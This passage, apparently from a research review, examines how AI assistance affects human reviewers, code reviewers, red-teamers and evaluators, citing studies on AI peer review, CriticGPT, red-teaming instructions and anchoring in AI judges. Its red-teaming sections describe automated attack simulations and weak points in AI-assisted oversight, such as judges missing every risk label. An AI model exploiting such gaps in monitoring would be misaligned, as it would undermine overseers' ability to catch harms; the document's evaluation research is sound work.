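Many reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI while reviewing. To find out what such reviewers might gain or lose, we need to know how an AI's criticisms differ from those people make without it.

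Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged criticisms of papers in their own subfields. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which could also read any code the authors had submitted. In the table, a "strong" criticism is one the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported.

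| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Strong criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of strong criticisms than the best human. Importance is partly a matter of opinion, however, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

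The percentages also don't reflect how many criticisms each reviewer made. Each AI could make at most five, while human reviews averaged about nine. The scientists gave 544 strong ratings to criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 to those from GPT-5.2. An author would therefore get about twice as many strong criticisms from the top-rated human as from GPT-5.2, but also more weak ones.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% were strong. The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers' checks of statistics and methods, followed by their reading of code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation didn't match the published algorithm. The expert who judged this criticism was impressed and said they didn't regularly read code because it took too much time.

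The AI reviewers also missed many of the humans' strong criticisms. On average, one AI raised 36% of them, and all three together raised 59%. If the journals had used only these AI reviewers, they would have lost the other 41%.

Some of the AI reviewers' criticisms were misguided because they didn't account for a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail to reproduce its analysis, but physicists at CERN normally keep that material within the collaboration. A reviewer would need domain expertise to reject this criticism, but could catch other mistakes just by reading the paper carefully. For example, Claude criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it.

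A single AI raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%), but it commented on 64% of the places that the human had criticised, compared with 44% for another human. An AI's review may therefore be a better guide to where to look than to what is wrong there. A reviewer who only decides whether the AI's complaint about an equation is fair could miss a different problem that they might have found by checking the equation independently.

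### How much the AI reviewers overlapped

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from different AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from different humans.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. Suppose two reviewers make four criticisms each and agree completely. Four of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 25%. If they make nine each and agree completely, only nine of 81 pairs match, or 11%. Adjusted for review length, the AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as the humans, not six or seven times.

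The human figure is also uncertain. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to match criticisms, and in a test it wrongly matched about 3% of those that were different, roughly the rate at which two humans' criticisms really matched. They corrected for these errors, but the correction is less reliable when real matches are so rare.

Kim and colleagues then calculated what authors of 53 of the papers would have received from different panels.

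| Panel | All criticisms | Made by only one reviewer | Strong and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The last two columns make the all-AI panel look worse than it was, because they leave out any problem that two reviewers mentioned. If we count each shared problem once, three AIs raised roughly six to eight problems per paper, and three humans raised 16 to 19. The human panel raised more partly because its members could write longer reviews.

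In this calculation, authors lost little when an AI replaced one human reviewer. But the calculation assumes that the remaining humans review the paper without seeing the AI's comments. If they all start from the same AI review, they may raise fewer different criticisms.

### An early judgment that spread

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge the criticisms, as an editor might to remove weak ones. It considered all the criticisms of a paper in one session, and its early judgments seemed to influence later ones.

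One paper described a silicon LED, but some of a human reviewer's comments appeared to be about a different paper. GPT-5.4 concluded that the reviewer was discussing the wrong paper and rejected one comment after another for almost the same reason. Some of the rejected comments did concern the LED, including those on heat, current limits and measurement temperatures, and the experts rated these as correct.

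For another paper, GPT-5.4 gave several AI reviewers' concerns about replication the highest significance rating, with nearly identical reasoning each time. The experts consistently considered them less important. The researchers inferred from such explanations that the model's early judgments were influencing later ones, and they suggest judging each criticism separately. Presenting the same criticisms in a different order would be a stronger test of this influence.

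An error that spreads like this could make an editor lose most of a useful review. More generally, using GPT-5.4 as a filter reduced the number of strong criticisms made by only one of three human reviewers from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper. GPT-5.4 was also too likely to accept criticisms because they used technical language. Ten of the 13 criticisms that it accepted but both experts had rejected came from AI reviewers, which wrote only about a third of the criticisms in the study.

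### What a reviewer who follows the AI would gain and lose

No one in this study saw an AI's comments while reviewing a paper, but the results allow a rough estimate of how much those comments might add. The top-rated and lowest-rated humans made an average of about 3.6 strong criticisms per paper, and the AI reviewers made about 2.3. If an AI raises 36% of a typical human's strong criticisms, they share about 1.3. The AI would then give the reviewer about one new strong criticism and miss about 2.3 of the reviewer's own.

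A reviewer who does all their usual work and then adds the AI's strong criticisms would have 4.6. One who submits the AI's review unchanged would have 2.3. For cases in between, let *k* be the share of their other strong criticisms that a reviewer still finds after seeing the AI's review. The total is then

2.3 + 2.3 × *k*

This equals the unaided total of 3.6 when *k* is about 0.57, so the reviewer could lose up to 43% of the criticisms that the AI didn't make and still be no worse off. A loss of 45%, like the one Taib and colleagues measured for cancers the AI had missed, would leave the peer reviewer's total about the same as it was without the AI.

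When three reviewers all use the same AI, a much smaller loss is enough to cancel their gain, because the group gains the AI's new criticisms only once. Of the AI's four or so criticisms, about 0.5 are both strong and absent from every human review. The human panel had 3.9 strong criticisms that only one person made. If the AI raises 36% of those, 2.5 still depend on a single reviewer. Losing a fifth of those 2.5 would cancel the group's gain, and losing 45% would leave the panel with about 0.6 fewer strong criticisms than it had without the AI.

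These estimates assume that all strong criticisms are equally valuable and that reviewers recognise the AI's mistakes. They also probably overstate how well the AI would protect the group, because it is less likely to raise a criticism that only one human thought of.

The later model versions that Kim and colleagues tested didn't consistently cover more of what people find. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the humans' strong criticisms, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 raised 27%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's share to 42%, without reducing the proportion of its criticisms that were strong. These AI reviewers may therefore miss some criticisms because of their instructions, not their ability.

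### Developers who review with AI at work

Code reviewers have more everyday experience with AI assistance. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and 2,590 answered at least part of a survey in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code.

The most common problem was that AI comments missed some important issues, which 54% of respondents said happened at least half the time. Respondents could report only the misses that someone noticed, so the real figure could be higher. But human reviewers also miss important issues, and the survey doesn't show whether they miss more or fewer than the AI.

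Most respondents (78%) said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Both opinions can be right, since reviewers, like readers of mammograms, can find more faults overall while missing more of the ones AI doesn't flag.

The developers suggested useful remedies, such as giving the AI project-specific instructions, for most of the main problems but not for overreliance. Over half had seen or used several AI agents, or several passes by one agent, on the same change. Interviewees said these sometimes caught the same issues, which fits the overlap between AI reviewers of scientific papers.

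In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a program's design and purpose, which fits the idea that AI frees attention for more important work. However, 47% said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often.

AI review tools may not have caused that. AI also helps people write code, and 60% of respondents said they more often received changes that were too large. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, but Newman and colleagues suggest heavy workloads may lead people to adopt the tools. If so, reviewers may use any time they save to get through the queue instead of reading unflagged code.

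### A review upfront or help on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI help for developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. In one, the AI began with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it only answered the developer's questions. Ten employees each reviewed two real code changes, one with each kind of help, and the researchers varied which change came with which kind.

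They created the second version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that reviewers focus on the places an AI highlights. One participant had the same concern about getting the AI's list first: "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". This participant suggested that the AI summarise the change first, and that reviewers then look for problems themselves before asking it whether there were any more.

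Most participants nevertheless preferred to get the AI's review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred help on request when they knew the code well or wanted full control. Starting with the AI's review is a sensible way to save effort, but it could be risky. People who don't know the code have the most to gain from an overview, but they may be least able to tell what it leaves out.

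Another participant thought the AI's review would help most in teams whose members usually skim a change and approve it. If they weren't going to read the code closely anyway, the AI's review can't take much attention away from it. The effect of AI assistance therefore depends on how carefully people would have worked without it, and an experiment with attentive volunteers may overestimate how careful reviewers usually are.

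The researchers studied preferences and didn't count faults, so we can't tell which version helped people find more of them. The participants were also using the tool for the first time, so their preferences might change with practice.

### Usage data on fluency and checking

Records of ordinary AI use cover far more people, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* is based on nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from January 2026. In most of them, users refined their requests or built on Claude's answers. In these conversations, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context as in the rest.

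This is not clear evidence that more skilled users check more. Questioning an answer itself lengthens a conversation, and longer conversations offer more opportunities to object. The comparison is also between conversations, not between experienced and inexperienced users. A beginner may have a long exchange because the first answer was poor, while a practised user may get a good answer with one request and leave.

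Users also checked less when Claude produced what looked like a finished product, such as code or a document. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*, they gave more precise instructions in these conversations but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context. The rocket engineers were similarly reluctant to question a detailed CAD model because it looked complete.

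The Decoder reports another possible explanation from Anthropic, that factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a user interface. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* adds that people may check the result elsewhere by running code or showing a draft to colleagues. In this data, a developer who runs Claude's code and fixes a bug without mentioning it to Claude looks the same as one who never checked.

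## Red-teamers and evaluators of AI systems

Red-teamers have to decide what to look for, whereas code reviewers have a finished change to read. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might misbehave, so an assistant that suggests where to look could help or hinder red-teamers more than other reviewers.

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether tool fluency narrows what red-teamers and evaluators of AI systems notice. Researchers have compared programmers, radiologists and screeners of start-up proposals with and without AI help, but apparently not human red-teamers. No one seems to have compared red-teamers practised with an AI assistant to equally knowledgeable ones who are new to it, either. The evidence on people who rate AI-written answers is better.

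### Eleven red-teamers with an AI partner

The nearest we have to direct evidence is a user study in *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026). Eleven people who test AI systems for a living spent about ten minutes reworking test prompts by hand, then ten minutes using a tool with a fixed menu of options. They spent the last half hour using a new tool, where they described an imaginary user and an AI wrote prompts to suit that person.

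All 11 participants said they would not have thought of some of the directions the AI took, even though they had written the descriptions themselves. Several found the AI's suggestions most useful when they had been repeating the same strategies, and five said a suggestion had led them to think of a context that the suggestion itself didn't mention. If these impressions are accurate, the assistant widened their search. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers rarely found serious faults beyond those the AI had listed.

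But everyone used the new tool last and for three times as long, after 20 minutes of practice at the task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the tool's effect from that of the order. They also built the tool and recruited participants through their own networks. Like the designers who answered surveys about CAD, red-teamers can describe the ideas a tool gave them but not the ones they would have had without it.

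Participants who made more edits to the AI's prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who described more imaginary users had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that reworking the AI's output is the more productive strategy. But each edit gave a participant another chance to succeed, so successes would tend to rise with edits even if editing didn't improve the prompts. With 11 participants, one or two unusual ones could also produce much of the pattern.

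The experiment doesn't show the effect of fluency, because nobody had time to become practised with the tool. Suggestions that surprise someone in the first half hour may become predictable after a month, or the user may learn how to get more surprising ones. Deng and colleagues call for studies that follow people over repeated sessions.

They also tested their method without people, and measured variety by how few words the AI's prompts had in common. An existing automated method scored 0.59. When the AI wrote every prompt for the same imaginary person, the score was lower for three of the four people they tried (0.55 to 0.58) and higher for the fourth (0.63). When the AI kept inventing new people, the scores were between 0.63 and 0.67. A team that shares one fixed set-up may therefore produce more similar tests than a team that varies it. Shared words are a crude measure, though, since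 two prompts can test for the same harm in different words.

### Instructions and what an exercise can find

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise can narrow the search before anyone opens a tool. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 past exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, examples and whether they defined harm. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single area, such as medicine.

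To test whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for people. They had a language model adapt each one to three areas of harm and three levels of detail. The broadest version named the whole area, the next named part of it, and the narrowest also named one specific harm within that part. For each of the resulting 45 sets, a model wrote 100 prompts, which the researchers tried on five target models. This made 22,500 simulated attempts, of which 20,812 remained after the researchers removed failed responses.

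| Area of harm | Whole area named | Part of it named | One specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Each figure is the share of attempts that produced a harmful response, as judged by another AI. Specifying the target more narrowly lowered this share for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, the share was lowest at the middle level of specificity and highest at the narrowest.

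A lower yield can have causes other than a narrower search. On autonomy, the researchers think that narrow instructions left the attacking model less room to explore. But on physical harm, they attribute the lower yield against one well-guarded model to its refusal of prompts that named something severe, so those attempts may have failed because the target's defences worked.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". In their statistical model, changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not much less than the 1.31 for changing the target model. Anyone reading that an exercise found few harms therefore needs to know what its instructions asked for. Whatever the simulations found, an exercise also can't show that a model is free of harms nobody looked for. The yield measures how often attempts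 succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered, so it is only indirect evidence about coverage.

Instructions with examples had a higher yield than those without (21.7% vs. 14.4%). The examples may not have caused the difference, because the five original sets also differed in other ways. Even if they did, a higher yield could come with less variety, as when designers copy features of an example they have seen.

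All the attackers were models, so these results apply to people only by analogy. A person may get bored, misread the instructions or ignore them because something else looks suspicious. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants, and they hope their simulations will encourage such studies.

### Keyword lists and automated tools at work

Interviews suggest that instructions can also limit what people look for. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One worked in a team of four at a social media company, where each member monitored a different set of keywords and their discussions stayed within those sets. An outside expert on a government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce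 them.

Like an AI reviewer's list of warnings, a keyword list directs people's attention and can make the work seem complete once they have dealt with every item. In these cases, though, the organisation imposed the restriction, so more skilful or attentive red-teamers wouldn't necessarily have been free to look elsewhere. Ren and colleagues describe companies that aimed to meet the regulator's minimum, and an engineer at one said it tried to be only the "second least" compliant.

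Some organisations also discouraged red-teamers from reporting or pursuing what they had found. One participant said leaders became furious and ordered the team to stop after it exposed a serious weakness in a weather prediction system. Another recalled a boss hinting that the defending team should win. Red-teamers may therefore have noticed a harm even if it is missing from their final report.

One participant thought that knowing how developers had trained a model made red-teamers less creative, because they looked for the faults the training method suggested. This is a single opinion, but the effect it describes resembles what happened to the chess players, whose knowledge of a familiar win kept them from seeing a shorter one. Knowing a system well could help red-teamers find the faults they expect but make them less likely to find others.

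Of the 15 people in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on those available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. People who avoid a tool can't tell us much about the effects of using it fluently, and the tools have probably improved since these interviews. A few participants did use AI for particular tasks. One red-teamer started using ChatGPT to write variations of test material, and the whole team adopted the practice. This let a small team do more, but one model then influenced everyone's tests, and nobody measured whether those tests became more alike.

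Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that automation should help red-teamers develop their skills as well as save time. They draw on the history of content moderation, in which people decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Automated filters can wrongly flag acceptable posts, especially on sensitive subjects, and reviewing those posts leaves moderators less attention for harmful ones. Moderators also learn to recognise particular kinds of material, such as terrorist content, through long practice. If software took over most of those decisions, newcomers might get too little practice to develop this skill.

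Zhang and colleagues want tools to support people's judgment. For instance, software could train newcomers on gradually more disturbing material or write variations on an expert's prompt. They also want red-teamers to keep discretion over important decisions, because standard tests may miss risks that depend on a community's norms or politics.

The proposal is reasonable, but the paper includes no experiment. Writing variations by hand may help an expert discover a new kind of failure, or it may be tedious work that leaves less time for discovering one. There is also a strong argument for automating some of this work, because reading harmful material all day can damage people's mental health, and most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support.

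### What OpenAI's critics added in 2024

Experiments with raters provide the best evidence against the worry that AI assistance makes evaluators miss more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code, choosing ones that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

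Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers attribute this partly to the contractors' shorter reviews and their unfamiliarity with some of the Python libraries, so CriticGPT seems to have made up for gaps in domain expertise.

In a test on ChatGPT's own mistakes, some contractors started from CriticGPT's review. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive (less likely to omit a clear and serious problem) than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. Even if the AI's list narrowed the contractors' attention, they still missed less than those working alone.

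Contractors using CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. They therefore contributed mainly by removing bad complaints rather than by finding problems it had missed.

Such totals can have more than one explanation. Suppose the AI finds 70 of 100 bugs and an unaided person finds 40, including 10 that the AI missed. Together, they could find 80. If the person finds only 70 when starting from the AI's review, they may have missed those 10, or they may have found them but deleted 10 of the AI's correct comments. Counting the bugs the AI flagged separately from those it missed would distinguish the two explanations.

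McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% that poorly. This comparison exaggerates the critic's influence on raters, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and these were presumably worse to begin with. The critic was still useful, since it helped find hundreds of errors that the first raters had overlooked.

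The researchers warn that a critic may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. If all raters start from the output of a critic that misses the same security flaw, they may all approve code that contains it, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to write more code with that flaw. The ideal experiment would compare models trained on ratings made with and without a critic, but the researchers considered this too expensive.

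CriticGPT is now outdated, and the code it reviewed was usually short. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the AI systems of the time, so their contractors' results also don't show how well leading specialists would have done.

### Advice without an answer key

Many judgments about AI safety have no known correct answer to check against, unlike tests with a planted bug. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. If they can, people could consult them when choosing what to study. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig et al. estimate that other human experts would agree on 77%.

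Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience scored the AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues compared these judgments with the scores of researchers who had taken part in a different discussion, so the agreement didn't come from two people persuading each other.

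The final test included only strongly confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. It also measures agreement, and ten researchers from the same field could share a mistake. Experts hardly agree with one another on the less clear cases, so we can't use their preferences there to tell good advice from bad.

Baig and colleagues obtained the 77% by randomly choosing one other researcher's score for each proposal in a pair, because often nobody else had scored both. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The models' scores are also uncertain, by roughly ten percentage points in either direction. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are good at many other tasks, scored near chance. Fable 5 was the only leading model tested to score above the range guessing could easily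 produce, and only narrowly.

Suppose a human evaluator and an AI each pick the better of two proposals. The human is right 77% of the time and the AI 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 45 of 100 pairs, with the human right on 31 of those and the AI on 14. An evaluator who defers to the AI in half of these disagreements, at random, will fall from 77% to about 68%. One who defers only when the AI is right will reach 91%. So even a weak adviser can help someone who can tell good advice from bad, but people often can't, as with the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions.

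The models' mistakes also followed patterns that a user could easily overlook. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model assigned to one being better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Someone who asks only once won't see this. Fable 5 agreed with experts only 48% of the time when it used little computation, so a user who wanted a quick answer would have done no better than guessing.

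Models had particular trouble comparing proposals written in response to the same question. They favoured the one that answered the question more directly, although they, like the experts, had been told not to focus on that. Fable 5 agreed with experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that came from the same question. An evaluator who asked it to choose between answers to one question could have done better by guessing, which would give about nine.

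A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough to work with. The reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. This criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure the best possible judgment. But busy evaluators may spend no more than ten minutes on a proposal, and hurried people are the most likely to rely on an assistant.

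*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a related weakness in AI-written research proposals. Experts compared the proposals with papers published by human researchers, without knowing which were AI-written. The AI's proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so polished writing could make a weak proposal hard for a non-specialist to spot. AI ideas that appeared in none of the human papers did worst. In the comparison of reviews of Nature-family papers, by contrast, most criticisms that only an AI had made were correct. AI advice about faults in existing work may widen an evaluator's view more usefully than advice about which work to do next.

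High agreement with experts can also hide a failure to detect risks. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched 39 of a researcher's 54 safety-risk labels (72%). All 39 were for outputs the researcher considered safe, and the judge matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk. A judge that called every output safe would have matched 80%. The pilot is weak evidence about AI judges in general, because one person wrote both the test items and the labels, and the judge assessed some of its own outputs. Still, it shows why evaluators should check how an assistant performs on the rare dangerous cases before they trust its overall accuracy.

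### AI judges that see an earlier score

People may also ask an AI to check a judgment they have already made, or have one AI check another's. The result is a second opinion only if the first judgment doesn't influence it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), researchers had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were moderate to good answers to tasks such as summarisation and code review.

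In one condition, a model received only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another, it also received the attempt number, an earlier score and a note that the answer was a revision. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models nevertheless gave lower scores when it was included. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for one version of Llama to 0.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

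In the models that the researchers examined more closely, the exact value of the earlier score seemed to matter little. A score just below the pass mark lowered the new score about as much as a very low one did. The models may therefore have been responding to the news that the text had failed, which differs somewhat from experiments on human anchoring, where the particular number influences people's judgments. The models also didn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a real score would normally be some evidence of quality. But if a checker lowers its score because an earlier judge gave a low one, its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

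The effect was weakest for code review, averaging 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks. This is hard to explain by saying that code leaves less room for opinion, because factual questions should too, and the average fall there was 0.34 points.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used data from a company's classification system, with correct labels supplied by people. Wrong earlier labels blocked 48% of the AI judge's corrections and turned about 10% of its correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither telling a judge to disregard the earlier information nor asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on numerical scores, although telling it to disregard the information did improve accuracy in the classification test. The models were mostly from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

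Suppose a red-teamer wrongly labels 100 outputs as harmless, and an AI that hasn't seen the labels would correct 60 of them. If seeing the labels blocks 48% of those corrections, the AI will correct only about 31. The two will then agree on about 69 wrong labels instead of 40, and a manager who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust those labels more.

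## Experiments that change when and how the assistance appears

A reviewer who misses a fault while looking at an AI's list may have lost the ability to find it, or may still have that ability but have looked elsewhere. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing when the list appears. If reviewers who read the work first find faults that equally skilled reviewers miss after seeing the list, the order of information caused the misses. If both groups miss them, they may have lost some skill, kept a habit they learned with the tool, or never been able to find such faults. The Polish colonoscopy doctors, for example, found fewer adenomas on days without AI, so showing the AI's marks later wouldn't have prevented that loss.

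Most participants in these experiments were new to the tool, so they had no time to lose any skill. The results can show that when the assistance appears is enough to make people miss things, but not that it is the only cause among people who have used a tool for years.

### Early tests of judging first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgments to make people think. They showed 199 lay participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the questions, its list left out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so participants had to notice the omission, much like a reviewer looking for a fault that a tool hasn't flagged.

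Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make a decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

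Forcing people to think recovered a little less than half of what they had lost to the AI's errors. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the AI's answer may be no better than waiting briefly for it.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% if they had to think. Those who had to think seem to have rejected some correct advice, which cancelled most of the gain from forcing when the AI was wrong. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which interface is safer.

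Experts might behave differently from lay people recruited online. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates immediately, and the other eight saw them after recording their own diagnoses.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The AI flagged every finding it rated at least 60% likely, so the researchers could compare findings just above and just below that threshold. Just above it, the AI-first group reported 48% of findings and the judge-first group 40%. Just below it, the AI-first group reported 20% and the judge-first group 25%. The flag itself therefore seems to have influenced the AI-first group, although the difference below the threshold could be due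 to chance.

Overall accuracy was about the same, 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The AI alone scored 94%, but radiologists who had already decided made little use of it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 decisions. That was about 5% of the decisions on which they had disagreed with the AI. They found it useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the AI-first group, and gave it much lower ratings for speeding up their work, though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. The AI-first radiologists also agreed more with one another.

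### Newer experiments with language models

These early studies used simulated or fairly simple advice, whereas a language model can generate arguments for a wrong answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that order still matters. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge first, see AI advice first, or work without AI, and analysed answers from 218.

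The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the advice was misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading advice described the student's silence as a lack of engagement and did not account for the notes or completed tasks.

| | Judged first | Saw AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
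| Correct plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct plan and reason, correct advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as those without AI, as we would expect if the advice had distracted people who were able to find the answer. An extra look at the scenario doesn't explain the difference, because the AI-first group could also reread it and revise their answers.

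If these were the true effects, judging first would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the one-point loss when the advice was correct is very uncertain, so the threshold could be much higher, or there could be no loss. The participants were also trainees, and experts may have less trouble resisting bad advice.

A trial with qualified doctors gave a less favourable result for judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, while those who judged first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. Chance could explain the final three-point difference between the groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored significantly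 higher, by 9 points.

The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following its advice was usually a good idea. The researchers didn't plant errors in that advice, so the trial can't show which group would have been better at catching them. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies that also gives some support to early access. Clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other, though a hand-off isn't necessarily the same as judging first.

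Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI could copy the doctor. When the doctor judged first, the AI received the doctor's answers and was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't received them. A team that wants two independent opinions must therefore also hide the human's judgment from the AI.

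Later advice can still sway people who have already recorded a judgment. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that a number influenced people less when it appeared after the relevant information than when it appeared before. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made an assessment moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further under time pressure. That could be sensible if the AI is as accurate as they are, but it leaves less of the original disagreement for anyone else to examine.

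### Evidence without a verdict

Assistance can also supply only the material for a judgment and leave the judgment to the person. In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. They recruited the raters online for general competence, not fact-checking skill. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

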